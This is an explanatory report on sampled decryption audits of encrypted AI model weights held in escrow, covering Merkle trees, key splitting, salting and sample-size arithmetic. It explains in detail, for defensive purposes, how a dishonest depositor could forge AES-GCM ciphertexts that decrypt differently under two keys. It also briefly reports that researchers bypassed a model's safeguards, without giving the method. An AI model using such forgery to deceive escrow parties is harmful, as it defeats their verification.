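# Merkle commitments and sampled decryption audits of escrowed AI model weights

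## The problem the audit answers and the tools it uses

A developer can place an encrypted copy of an AI model in escrow so that other states can keep using the model if someone later cuts them off. The deposit is mainly the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which make up the model together with the code that runs them. A sampled decryption audit checks such a deposit. The developer publishes a short cryptographic value that commits it to the exact contents of every piece of the weights, an auditor picks some pieces at random, and the parties holding the deposit decrypt only those pieces. Nobody appears to have run this exact audit on AI weights or published a protocol for it, but its parts are well established.

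Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into ciphertext, and good ciphertext looks like random noise to anyone without the key. A state that receives 2 TB of ciphertext therefore cannot tell whether it holds a working model or the output of a random number generator, since both can have the same file size and give the same results on statistical tests. It also cannot detect honest mistakes, such as a copying job that stopped halfway or a key that nobody saved. Without an audit, the state would discover the problem only when it decrypts the file on the day it needs the model, when the developer may be unwilling or legally unable to send a better copy.

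### Why states want a deposit

The feared loss of access happened in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic, a US developer, released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company an export control directive ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes the directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

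Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the controls ended. The government had acted on a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that weaker models could do the same things, but it trained a new filter against the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after nineteen days. Mythos 5 had returned earlier for some US organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over wider access for its international partners. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

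RUSI concluded that the United States can cut allied users off from a frontier model overnight. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note by France's advisory AI and Digital Council, treated the suspension as a real use of the long-discussed "kill switch". It also recalled that Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an executive order.

It is less clear that an escrow would have helped. Fable 5 was three days old on 12 June, so its weights would have had to reach the escrow at release or before. Enough of the keyholders would have had to be outside US jurisdiction, and the states cut off would have needed data centres able to run the model. Opening a deposit might not have been worthwhile for a gap of nineteen days. The episode does show how quickly access can be cut off. Nobody would have had time to check a deposit after the letter arrived, so any checking has to happen while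 relations are still good.

Before June 2026, states already had reasons to want more than a customer's access. Clare, Manning and Dennis warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that some arrangements for sharing AI could make recipients dependent on the leading states, which may then use that dependence to influence them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that states in a jointly funded project may ask for the trained weights themselves, partly because running the model in several countries could be faster and more efficient. The proposal closest to an escrow is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress. To stop the United States from taking the model for itself, the project would encrypt the weights, distribute parts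 to the founding members, and allow decryption only if two-thirds of them agree. A member would still want to know what its part contained.

### The parties and what each of them fears

The depositor is the developer or state that places the encrypted weights in escrow. Custodians store the ciphertext, and each holds a share of the decryption key. A beneficiary is a party promised access if the escrow opens. An auditor checks the deposit on the beneficiaries' behalf.

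The beneficiary fears that the deposit is junk, for the reasons above. It has probably given something in exchange, perhaps money or a promise not to build a rival model, and it cannot inspect the deposit.

The depositor fears that the weights will leak. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes weights as the end product of a developer's whole investment and warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. A thief could also remove the safeguards and pass the model on. Every piece an auditor reads is a small authorised disclosure of the weights, so the depositor will want the auditor to read as few pieces as possible.

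Custodians fear being blamed when a piece fails to decrypt. The depositor may have deposited rubbish, or a custodian may have lost or damaged a key share, and an outsider may not be able to tell which. Even experts lose key shares. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the field's academic society, ran an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key, and all three parts were needed to read the result. One trustee lost his part, so the society had to annul the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The trustee resigned, and NDTV reported that future elections would need only two of the three keys.

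In Basel in 2026, officials could not open an electronic ballot box with more than 2,000 votes from Swiss citizens abroad. Swissinfo's *Que pensent les spécialistes du mystère de l'urne de vote électronique verrouillée* describes a box with two digital locks and three copies of each key on USB sticks. All the copies depended on the same additional code, which evidently worked before the vote and failed after it. Two investigations followed, one of them by the public prosecutor. A custodian of AI weights who reads about such a case has good reason to want a written record that its share worked on a given date, which an audit would supply.

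### Hashes, commitments and a tree of four shards

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same data always gives the same value. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the data from the value or find two different pieces of data that share a value (this last property is called collision resistance). A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, a short value that fixes data without revealing it. If the depositor publishes the hash today and discloses the data next year, anyone can hash the disclosed data and check whether the result matches the published hash.

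If outsiders can guess the data, they can hash their guesses and look for a match. The usual defence is to hash the data together with a secret random value, called a salt.

If the depositor commits to the whole set of weights with a single hash, the auditor must see all the weights to check it. Cutting the weights into shards avoids this problem. Each shard is encrypted under its own key, and the parties open it whole or not at all. The depositor commits to each shard separately, then joins the commitments in a Merkle tree by hashing them together in pairs, hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. This value, the root, commits the depositor to every shard.

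The procedure is short enough to do by hand with four shards and a toy hash function. The shards are the numbers 12, 45, 7 and 30. A shard's hash is the remainder when its square is divided by 97. A pair's hash is the remainder when five times the left value plus three times the right value is divided by 97. Because the multipliers differ, swapping two different values within a pair changes the pair's hash.

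| Node of the tree | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 (shard is 12) | 12² = 144 | 47 |
| Leaf 2 (shard is 45) | 45² = 2025 | 85 |
| Leaf 3 (shard is 7) | 7² = 49 | 49 |
| Leaf 4 (shard is 30) | 30² = 900 | 27 |
| Left node, from leaves 1 and 2 | 5×47 + 3×85 = 490 | 5 |
| Right node, from leaves 3 and 4 | 5×49 + 3×27 = 326 | 35 |
| Root, from both nodes | 5×5 + 3×35 = 130 | 33 |

The depositor publishes only the root, 33. When the auditor later asks for shard 3, the depositor supplies the shard, 7, and two hashes: 27 for leaf 4 and 5 for the left node. The auditor squares 7 to get 49, combines 49 with 27 to get 35, and combines 5 with 35 to get 33. This matches the root, so 7 was the third shard when the depositor made the commitment. The two supplied hashes are an inclusion proof, the hashes along one path of the tree that show a given shard belongs under the root. The auditor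 learns nothing about shards 1, 2 and 4 except hashes.

If the depositor had tried to pass off an 8 as shard 3, the same steps would have ended at 64, and the auditor would have caught it. But a 90 would have passed, because 90² also leaves a remainder of 49. Such a match is called a collision, and collisions are easy to find by hand in a function this simple. The scheme depends on real hash functions making them infeasible to find.

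Inclusion proofs stay small as the tree grows, because doubling the number of shards adds only one hash. The running example in this report is a reference deposit of one trillion weights at two bytes each, or 2 TB, cut into 2,000,000 shards of 1 MB. An inclusion proof in that tree needs 21 hashes, or 672 bytes at 256 bits per hash, and the shard itself is about 1,500 times as large.

### Splitting the key

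Hashes establish what the depositor committed to. The audit also involves decryption, which no single custodian should be able to perform alone. Threshold decryption therefore requires a set number of custodians, called a quorum, to take part.

Shamir secret sharing, the usual way to split a key, is easiest to see with a straight line. Suppose the key is 20. Draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at height 20 and rises by 5 with each step to the right. Custodian 1 receives the line's height at the first step, 25, custodian 2 receives 30, and custodian 3 receives 35. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find that it crosses the axis at 20. One custodian alone has a single point, and a line through that point could cross the axis at any height. A quorum of three needs a parabola instead of a line, and larger quorums need polynomials of higher degree. Practical schemes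 do the arithmetic with remainders, as in the toy hash, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. In threshold decryption, each custodian applies its own share to the ciphertext and somebody combines the partial results into plaintext, so the key is never reassembled. If each shard has its own key, a quorum can decrypt shard 3 without decrypting the others.

A larger quorum protects better against collusion but makes it easier for lost keys or refusals to block an opening. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses designs in which a model runs only if all parties agree, which suits a depositor worried about collusion. The IACR had the same rule, and one lost key ruined its election. Its new rule survives a lost key, but two trustees acting together can now read everything. Forethought's two-thirds rule falls in between. It lists nine founding members, so six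 would have to agree. The deposit could therefore survive three lost shares, but any four members could block an opening.

### The treaty escrow of 2018

The closest published precedent is an arms-control proposal, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018). It addresses a deadlock between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear sites and weapons at the start of talks, but North Korea could not safely give one because it would also be a list of targets if the talks collapsed. The paper proposes that North Korea commit cryptographically to the full declaration at the outset and disclose it one site at a time.

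The proposal for North Korea lays a grid over a map of the country, from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude, for a total of 151,200 points. Each point has its own leaf in a Merkle tree. The point's grid coordinates, written in binary and joined into an 18-bit string, give the path from the root to that leaf. North Korea is expected to declare about 100 to 200 sites, and all the other leaves hold a commitment to the statement that nothing is there. Only the root becomes public at the beginning, and North Korean diplomats could bring it to the negotiations on a piece of paper.

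Each real site has a message in two layers. The outer layer holds the facility's type, coordinates and status, a random number chosen by North Korea, and a second random number supplied by the inspectors. North Korea could not have known the inspectors' number in advance, so it must have made the commitment after receiving it. The outer layer also contains the hash of the inner layer, which lists warheads, missiles and quantities of uranium and plutonium. North Korea can withhold the inner layer until shortly before an inspection.

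North Korea then discloses its sites gradually as diplomacy progresses. It freezes production and agrees not to move assets between sites, reveals a site with its inclusion proof, and lets inspectors visit to compare the site with the declaration. (The caption to the paper's four-site diagram mistakenly lists Hash 1 for the proof of site 4. The proof needs Hash 0, the node over the other pair of sites.) Confidence grows with each successful visit. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that it would grow faster if inspectors could choose sites at random. North Korea may prefer, however, to start with sites that are already known.

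The grid also deals with omissions. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates, and North Korea must show what the leaf for that point contains. Inspectors visit a declared site on schedule, but they make a special visit if the leaf lists nothing there, so leaving a site out is risky from the first day.

The cryptography is a fairly small concern. Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations, far more than any computer can perform. Hash functions can weaken as attacks improve, and researchers eventually produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash, but experts had expected this for years. To guard against such a break, the parties can combine several hash functions, one chosen by each side, so that the combination stays collision-resistant as long as one of them does.

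Much of this carries over to weights. The depositor commits to all the shards at once with a single short value and can then disclose one shard without exposing the others. An outside random number can date the commitment but not the model, because a depositor can make a new commitment to an outdated model.

The analogy with the treaty scheme fails at the inspection step. Treaty inspectors can visit a declared storage site and count what is there, but an opened shard of the reference deposit is a list of 500,000 numbers with no physical counterpart to check it against. The hash check shows only that these are the numbers the depositor committed to. A depositor who filled the shards with random numbers, then committed to them and encrypted them correctly, would pass that check every time. The treaty scheme relies mainly on comparing the declaration with the site, so the audit needs a substitute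 for that comparison, some way to tell whether the committed numbers are a model and, if so, which one.

Omissions are also harder to catch in a model. The Americans can name the coordinates of any place in North Korea, but an auditor can specify where a missing part of a model should be only if the depositor has also declared how the model is laid out.

The two schemes also differ in what the other party holds, although both use the word escrow. In the treaty design, North Korea keeps the declaration and supplies the readable text at each step, while the United States holds only a 256-bit hash. If North Korea stops cooperating, the United States cannot recover the undisclosed text from the hash. Escrowed weights, however, must remain usable after the depositor stops cooperating. The audit must therefore test the ciphertext and key shares that the custodians hold, because a depositor who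 answers from its own private copy proves nothing about them.

Treaty disclosure continues until the whole declaration is public, and with one or two hundred sites, inspectors could visit every one. A weights audit, however, has to stop early, because opening all 2,000,000 shards would reveal the weights the encryption protects. The beneficiary's confidence therefore has to come from a small random sample.

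### The audit in five steps

1. The depositor cuts the weights into shards, encrypts each under its own key, publishes the root of a Merkle tree over all of them, and gives the custodians the ciphertext and their key shares.
2. The parties agree how many shards to open, weighing the chance of catching a bad deposit against the amount of plaintext the auditor will see.
3. Once the root is public, they draw that many shards at random, by a method that none of them can predict or steer.
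4. A quorum of custodians decrypts the drawn shards from the ciphertext in their own storage, and no others.
5. The auditor checks each decrypted shard against its commitment and inclusion proof, and tells the beneficiaries whether the deposit passed.

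## Preparing the deposit: cutting, encrypting and committing

The depositor does most of the work of a sampled audit before sampling begins, and many of its mistakes go unnoticed until someone opens a shard. The steps below borrow from systems that build Merkle trees over weights for other purposes, mostly to check who trained or ran a model. The figures for the reference deposit are calculated, not measured.

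### Fixing the byte layout

A model's weights come in hundreds or thousands of tensors, which are named grids of numbers (a matrix is a two-dimensional tensor). A hash function works on a string of bytes, so the depositor has to decide how to convert the tensors to bytes. Storing them in a different order, or writing a matrix column by column instead of row by row, leaves the model unchanged but changes the hashes. The number format also affects the bytes. The number 1 is 3F80 in hexadecimal in bfloat16, a two-byte format common in training, but 3C00 in float16, another two-byte format. Software that reads 3F80 as float16 gets 1.875.

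*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a stranger's computer ran an agreed open model correctly. The model's owner sorts the tensors by name in dictionary order and hashes each one with SHA-256, together with its number format, shape and stride. The stride records how far apart neighbouring entries lie in memory, which distinguishes a matrix stored by rows from one stored by columns. Each tensor becomes one leaf of a Merkle tree, and a second tree covers the model's graph, the operations that use the weights. Dictionary order puts "layer 10" before "layer 2", so an engineer who mistakenly sorts by layer number will get a different byte string.

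*PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025) cuts the weights by size instead, into leaves of about 10 MB. It proposes a blockchain whose participants earn rewards for training models. A participant commits to the 32-bit weights and also publishes a less precise 4-bit copy of the model. Once the root is public, a random number that the participant could not have predicted selects one leaf. The participant reveals it, and verifiers compare it with the 4-bit copy, allowing for rounding. Orlicki concedes that one leaf is unlikely to expose a sophisticated forgery unless the forgery affects many parameters, and suggests opening several.

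Leaves that follow tensor boundaries work for Yao and colleagues, who settle disputes about one operation at a time, but they are a poor fit for an escrow. In a model with an internal width of 16,384, a square matrix takes up 537 MB at two bytes per weight, while a vector of the same width takes 33 kB. Opening one random leaf could therefore show the auditor almost nothing or a large piece of the model. Encrypted leaves of different lengths would also reveal the tensors' sizes. Leaves of equal length avoid both problems. An escrow also can't use Orlicki's 4-bit copy, because anyone could run it. A sensible deposit would use TAO's rules for ordering and describing the tensors, then cut the resulting byte string into equal pieces.

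The depositor also has to record the layout in a manifest that lists each tensor's name, shape, number format and position in the byte string. The manifest and the code that runs the model should be in the deposit, encrypted and committed like the weights. Without them, the beneficiaries could decrypt the weights but would not know how to assemble them into a working model.

An audit may not catch a missing manifest or a muddled layout. If one program writes the byte string, encrypts it and commits to it, every opened shard will match its commitment whatever the layout, and the beneficiaries will discover the problem when they try to load the model. If one program encrypts the weights and another commits to them, and the two order the tensors differently, nearly every opened shard will fail, which suggests a systematic error rather than a few damaged shards.

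### Cutting the weights into shards

The depositor now cuts the byte string into shards of equal length. If the depositor wants an erasure code, which adds redundancy so that the full byte string can be recovered when some shards are lost, it is applied at this step, before encryption. The table compares three shard sizes for the 2 TB reference deposit, with 32-byte hashes.

| Shard size | Weights per shard | Leaves | Levels in the tree | Inclusion proof |
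|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 500,000 | 2,000,000 | 21 | 672 bytes |
| 10 MB | 5 million | 200,000 | 18 | 576 bytes |
| 5 GB | 2.5 billion | 400 | 9 | 288 bytes |

The amount of plaintext that each opening reveals matters much more than proof size, since even the longest proof is under a kilobyte. Smaller shards let an auditor open a larger sample for the same exposure. Developers often split large models into files of around 5 GB for download, and a depositor might use those files as shards, but one 5 GB shard holds as many weights as a whole small language model. An auditor could instead open 5,000 shards of 1 MB and reveal the same amount of plaintext.

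Shards can also be too small. Each one needs its own wrapped key, salt and a few other values (described in the next steps), which total roughly 200 bytes. This adds 0.02% to the deposit with 1 MB shards. With 1 kB shards, it would add 20%, and the tree would have two billion leaves. The reference deposit uses 1 MB as a compromise, but 500 kB or 2 MB would work about as well.

If the depositor skips this step and encrypts a single 2 TB file, the auditor has to decrypt everything or nothing.

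### A key for every shard

Threshold decryption works on short messages, so it is impractical for a 1 MB shard. The depositor therefore encrypts each shard with a fast symmetric cipher under a fresh random 256-bit key, then encrypts that key so that only a quorum of custodians can recover it. The second step is known as key wrapping, and the two steps together as envelope encryption.

Wrapping uses public-key encryption, in which anybody can encrypt with a public key but only the matching private key can decrypt. The custodians jointly generate a public key so that each holds a share of the private key, which never exists in one place. To open shard 3, each custodian in the quorum applies its share to the third wrapped key. Combining the results gives the key to shard 3 and leaves the other 1,999,999 wrapped keys closed. The depositor should bind each shard's index to its wrapped key, so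 that nobody can relabel the wrapped key for shard 4 and get the custodians to open it as shard 3.

With elliptic-curve encryption, the usual choice today, two million wrapped keys take up about 160 MB, less than a hundredth of a percent of the deposit. Each wrapped key needs about 80 bytes: 32 for a one-time public value, 32 for the encrypted key and 16 for an integrity check.

A large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve encryption, though, and a thief could copy the deposit now and wait for one. The shards are less exposed. Bozhko's *RFC 9771*, a catalogue of the properties of encryption schemes, lists the widely used AES-GCM among those that would withstand this kind of attack. The wrapped keys are more vulnerable. ML-KEM, the US standard for quantum-resistant key exchange, needs 1,088 bytes per key at its middle setting, so wrapping two million keys with it would take a little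 over 2 GB, only 0.1% of the deposit. The greater difficulty is that threshold versions of such schemes are less mature than those for elliptic curves. Whether to switch to ML-KEM depends on how long the weights will remain valuable, which for a frontier model may be only a few years.

If the depositor used one key for all the shards, the first opening would give whoever combined the custodians' results the key to all 2 TB. The same would happen if the depositor computed two million shard keys from one master key and wrapped only the master, because the custodians would have nothing smaller to unwrap. No check on an opened shard would reveal either mistake, but the custodians can catch both beforehand by counting the wrapped keys to confirm there is one for each shard.

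### Encryption that only one key can open

Modern ciphers usually provide authenticated encryption. The encrypting program uses the key to compute a short tag, which it attaches to the ciphertext, and the decrypting program rejects any ciphertext whose tag does not match. In several common schemes, including AES-GCM, passing this check does not prove that the key is the right one.

Kampanakis, Halevi and colleagues (2025), in *Blockcipher-Based Key Commitment for Nonce-Derived Schemes*, explain that the standard security definitions assume legitimate users choose their keys at random. A malicious user who chooses the keys can fairly easily build one ciphertext that passes authentication under two keys and decrypts to a different plaintext under each. In an escrow, the depositor chooses the shard keys and is also the party the beneficiaries want to check.

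The trick works because an AES-GCM tag is a simple polynomial in the blocks of the ciphertext. In a toy version with two blocks, the tag is the remainder when (first block × *h*²) + (second block × *h*) + *m* is divided by 97, where the key determines the secret numbers *h* and *m*. Suppose key A gives *h* = 3 and *m* = 10, and key B gives *h* = 5 and *m* = 20. Someone who knows both keys can choose 4 as the first block and solve for the second block that makes the tags equal, which is 60. Under key A, the sum is 4×9 + 60×3 + 10 = 226, which leaves a remainder of 32. Under key B, it is 4×25 + 60×5 + 20 = 420, which also leaves 32. The ciphertext therefore passes the tag check under both keys, although its blocks decrypt to different numbers under each.

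Real AES-GCM uses different arithmetic, but the equation is just as easy to solve. A 1 MB shard has 62,500 blocks of 16 bytes, and the depositor needs to overwrite only one of them. The shard would then decrypt under key A to the true weights, except for eight corrupted ones, and under key B to noise. If the overwritten block held padding instead of weights, all the weights would be intact under key A.

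To profit from this, a dishonest depositor needs to give different keys to different people. Kampanakis and colleagues describe two ways. In a system with wrapped keys, an attacker can wrap one key for some users and another key for the rest. In a storage system that periodically replaces its keys, an attacker can encrypt a file under the old key and have readers decrypt it under the new one. An escrow could be open to both attacks. If it had one group of custodians in Europe and another in Asia, each with its own joint public key, the depositor would wrap every shard key twice. If the auditor sampled only through the European group, the Asian group could hold keys that turn the same ciphertext into noise. Custodians will also leave and join over the years, and each change may require new wrapped keys.

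According to NIST's *CVE-2020-8897* (2020), Amazon's encryption toolkits for four programming languages allowed such ciphertexts before version 2.0.0, which was especially dangerous when a message had several recipients. Menda, Len and colleagues showed in *Context Discovery and Commitment Attacks* that other schemes, including CCM, EAX and SIV, are also vulnerable.

The depositor therefore needs a key-committing scheme, in which nobody can feasibly find a ciphertext that two keys both open. One general fix adds a short value to the ciphertext, computed from the key and the nonce (a number that must differ each time the same key encrypts something). Finding two keys that give the same value must be infeasible. When the custodians decrypt, their software recomputes the value and stops if it differs. The version by Kampanakis and colleagues adds 32 bytes and three block cipher calls per message.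 Encrypting a 1 MB shard already takes tens of thousands of calls, so the extra time is negligible, and the extra storage is 64 MB for two million shards.

They also warn against using an object's index as its nonce and omitting the nonce from the stored ciphertext. A depositor with numbered shards could easily do this to save space, but some key-committing schemes would then lose their protection, so the nonce should be stored with the shard.

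Bozhko distinguishes key commitment, in which the ciphertext fixes the key, from full commitment, in which it also fixes the nonce, the plaintext and any associated data. Key commitment is enough here because the Merkle tree fixes the nonce and the ciphertext separately, and with the right key these allow only one plaintext.

A depositor has little opportunity for the attack if the escrow has a single group of custodians and its tree already commits to the one wrapped key for each shard. Such an escrow should still use key commitment, which adds little overhead. Without it, decrypting with the bad key raises no error, because the tag is valid under both keys. The beneficiaries with that key would find out only when they compared the decrypted shard with the plaintext commitment, possibly on the day they needed the model. The escrow must also check the key commitment at every decryption. In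 April 2026, more than five years after the original flaw became known, OSV's *CVE-2026-6550* (2026) recorded a bug in Amazon's Python toolkit that let a local attacker bypass the commitment rule through a shared store of keys.

### Two commitments in every leaf

Each leaf of the tree has to fix both the readable weights and the ciphertext that the custodians store. For shard *i*, the depositor computes three hashes:

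*Pᵢ* = H("plaintext", *i*, *sᵢ*, *Wᵢ*)

*Cᵢ* = H("ciphertext", *i*, *kᵢ*, *Eᵢ*)

*Lᵢ* = H("leaf", *i*, *Pᵢ*, *Cᵢ*)

*Wᵢ* is the shard's weights, *sᵢ* its salt, *kᵢ* the wrapped key and *Lᵢ* the leaf. *Eᵢ* is the encrypted shard with its nonce, tag and key-commitment value. Every item needs a fixed length or a length marker. Otherwise, "1, 23" and "12, 3" would produce the same bytes. The first formula closely follows *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a system for proving that an AI provider ran the model it advertised. Its leaves record intermediate results of a computation rather than weights, and each is a hash of a fixed tag, an address, a salt and the value.

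The depositor encrypts the salts together with the weights. If it kept the salts only in its own files, nobody could check a shard without its help.

Shard 3 of the toy tree, the number 7, can serve again as an example. The toy hash starts with a numeric tag and folds in the other items one at a time. Each step multiplies the running value by 5, adds 3 times the next item, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The tags are 1, 2 and 3, and the salt is 58. The plaintext commitment starts with tag 1. Folding in the index gives 5×1 + 3×3 = 14. Folding in the salt gives 5×14 + 3×58 = 244, which leaves 50. Folding in the shard gives 5×50 + 3×7 = 271, which leaves 77, the commitment. To encrypt the salt and the shard, the depositor generates 61 and 33 from the shard key, adds the first to the salt and the second to the shard, and again keeps the remainders, so 58 becomes 22 and 7 becomes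 40. The wrapped key in this example is 81.

| Hash | Items, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext commitment | tag 1, index 3, salt 58, shard 7 | 77 |
| Ciphertext commitment | tag 2, index 3, wrapped key 81, encrypted salt 22, encrypted shard 40 | 73 |
| Leaf | tag 3, index 3, plaintext commitment 77, ciphertext commitment 73 | 34 |

The auditor repeats these steps, starting from the ciphertext. A custodian hands over 81, 22 and 40, which hash to 73, so this is the ciphertext the depositor committed to. The quorum unwraps the key and subtracts 61 and 33 to get 58 and 7. These hash to 77, which combines with 73 to give the leaf, 34. The inclusion proof then links 34 to the root.

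Because the two commitments are separate, the auditor can see where a failure began. If a custodian's ciphertext does not match the ciphertext commitment, its copy is damaged or it received the wrong file. If the ciphertext matches and the quorum unwraps the key correctly, but the result does not match the plaintext commitment, the depositor made a defective shard. This distinction matters greatly to custodians worried about unfair blame. If the depositor gives them the list of plaintext commitments (64 MB for the reference deposit), they can also check their entire copy of the ciphertext on the day it arrives, without decrypting anything.

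The depositor commits to both the plaintext and the ciphertext of the shards. Without a ciphertext commitment, the depositor could answer every failure by claiming that the custodians had corrupted a good file, and nobody could prove otherwise. The auditor needs the plaintext commitment to check a decrypted shard against its declared contents, and this commitment stays the same if the depositor later encrypts the shard for new custodians.

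The salt stops people from testing guesses about the shard. In the toy example, the plaintext commitment without a salt would be 91, and an outsider who tried every possible shard from 0 to 96 would find that only 7 produces it. With a secret salt, every possible shard produces the commitment 77 for some value of the salt, so an outsider learns nothing about the shard from the commitment.

A real shard has 500,000 numbers, too many to guess blindly, but an outsider may start with a very good guess. Suppose the depositor adapted an openly published model and left some of its layers unchanged. Anyone with the list of unsalted hashes could arrange the public model in the same layout, hash its shards and look for matches. Each match would reveal a shard's exact contents, and the pattern of matches would show which layers the depositor had retrained. Even if the depositor had changed one two-byte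 weight somewhere in a shard, a determined attacker could try all of the roughly 33 billion possibilities. Comparing the hash lists from two successive versions of a secret model would also show which shards had changed.

*OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, hashes each chunk of the model with its index but without a salt. Yao and colleagues do not salt their weight hashes either, which is reasonable for public weights. A depositor that copied either method for a secret model would pass the audit but leak information without noticing. A single salt shared by all the shards would protect them only until the first opening, when the auditor would learn the salt for the other 1,999,999. A fresh 32-byte salt for every shard takes only 64 MB in total.

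The tags in the formulas distinguish the different kinds of hash, and the hashes higher up the tree need their own tag. In the original toy tree of four shards, leaves 1 and 2 were 47 and 85, and together they gave the left node, 5. If the depositor had used the same rule for leaves and pairs, it could present "47, 85" as a shard, with the single hash 35 as its proof, and the auditor would compute the correct root, 33. Separate tags prevent this. Fixed shard and proof lengths also help, since a real shard has a million bytes and a pair of hashes has 64.

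The depositor must also fix the number of leaves. A tree with 21 levels has room for 2,097,152 leaves, so 97,152 places in the reference deposit are empty. The depositor should fill them with a standard value under its own tag and publish the count of 2,000,000. Otherwise, it could claim that a place was empty when the auditor asks for a shard it doesn't want to reveal. Some trees fill gaps by repeating the last leaf, but this allows two lists of different lengths to have the same root, and the parties could then dispute the number of shards.

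None of this takes long to compute. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for a program that hashes and signs models. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, the program hashed the 2,276 GB of files for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, in 1,941 seconds (about 32 minutes). At that speed, hashing the reference deposit twice, once as plaintext and once as ciphertext, would take about an hour. The program cuts large files into 1 GB chunks and hashes the list of chunk hashes instead of building a Merkle tree. This works well for someone who downloads the whole model. But an auditor checking one of two million shards against such a list would need all the other hashes too, which is 64 MB of data instead of the 672 bytes a Merkle tree would require.

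### Signing, dating and publishing the root

A root binds the depositor only when other people have a copy that the depositor cannot change or disown. The depositor therefore adds a digital signature to the root, which only the holder of a private key can make but anyone can check. The root also needs a reliable date and a place where all parties can see the same version.

Meiklejohn and colleagues built their signing program on Sigstore, a project that does this for open-source software. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and creates a single-use signing key. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for perhaps ten minutes, that links the key to the publisher's identity. The publisher signs the model's hash and sends the signature to Rekor, a transparency log, which is a public list whose entries can be added but not changed. Rekor is itself a Merkle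 tree, and it returns an inclusion proof. The publisher can then delete the signing key. For the large models tested, signing added around half a second to the hashing time, and checking a signature took about 6 milliseconds.

Transparency logs make fraud visible, though they do not prevent it. They are modeled on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates that followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company. In an escrow, a log would expose a depositor that showed one root to the auditor and another to a beneficiary. Without a common log, the auditor's and beneficiary's checks could both pass, and they would learn of the difference only if they compared roots.

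The date matters because a depositor that knew the sample before fixing the root could prepare good shards at the sampled positions and fill the rest with junk. Orlicki's protocol guards against this by publishing the root well before the random number exists. An auditor who accepted a late root from such a depositor would find that every sampled shard passed, and only the dates would reveal the problem. The inspectors' random number in the 2018 treaty escrow shows the earliest date a commitment could have been made, while the log shows the latest.

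States that fear dependence on the United States may hesitate to rely on an American login for their escrow records. That dependence is limited, because anyone with the signature, the certificate and the log's proof can check them offline. Each beneficiary should keep its own copy of all three. The parties could also record the root in several places, including a treaty annex, since it is only 32 bytes. *OVIG* puts its roots on a blockchain, as does the prototype by Yao and colleagues, who note that a trusted central coordinator would also work.

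The escrow agreement should make signing compulsory. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, has long offered its users an older form of signature, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found it on fewer than 2% of models. Besides the root, the signed record should include the number of shards and their length, the hash function and encryption scheme, the custodians' joint public key, and a salted hash of the manifest. If the depositor leaves one of these out, it can choose the value after seeing which shards the auditor wants to open.

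## Deciding how many shards to open

After the root is published, the parties must decide how many shards the custodians will decrypt. If the auditor opens too few, a bad deposit can pass, but each extra opening shows the auditor another megabyte of readable weights. The deposit contains *N* shards, of which *D* are defective, meaning that their ciphertext does not decrypt to the committed plaintext. The auditor opens *n* shards, and the detection probability is the chance that at least one of them is defective.

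The figures for the reference deposit are again calculated, not measured, and they assume that the depositor could not predict the draw. They cover only this kind of defect, so a larger sample does not help detect random numbers that the depositor has correctly committed and encrypted.

### The chance of missing every defect

The detection probability is easier to calculate as one minus the chance that the auditor misses every defect. Suppose a deposit has ten shards, two of them defective, and the auditor opens three. The first shard is sound with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine are sound, and if the second is also sound, six of the remaining eight are. The chance that all three are sound is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47%, so the detection probability is 53%.

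The general formula has one fraction for each opening:

chance of missing = (*N* − *D*)/*N* × (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *D* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula. If the sample is a tiny part of the deposit, the fractions hardly change from one opening to the next, and all of them are close to 1 − *D*/*N*. The detection probability is then roughly

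1 − (1 − *D*/*N*)ⁿ

The simple formula would be exact if the auditor returned each shard to the pool before drawing the next. For the ten shards it gives 49% instead of 53%. It never overstates the chance of detection, because the true fractions shrink with every draw.

If 1% of the reference deposit is defective (20,000 shards), the auditor needs 299 openings for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad shard, and 459 for a 99% chance. Those 459 openings reveal 459 MB, or 0.023% of the weights. If only 0.1% is defective, the auditor needs about 4,603 openings for a 99% chance. With a single opening, as in Orlicki's basic protocol, the detection probability equals the share of defective shards.

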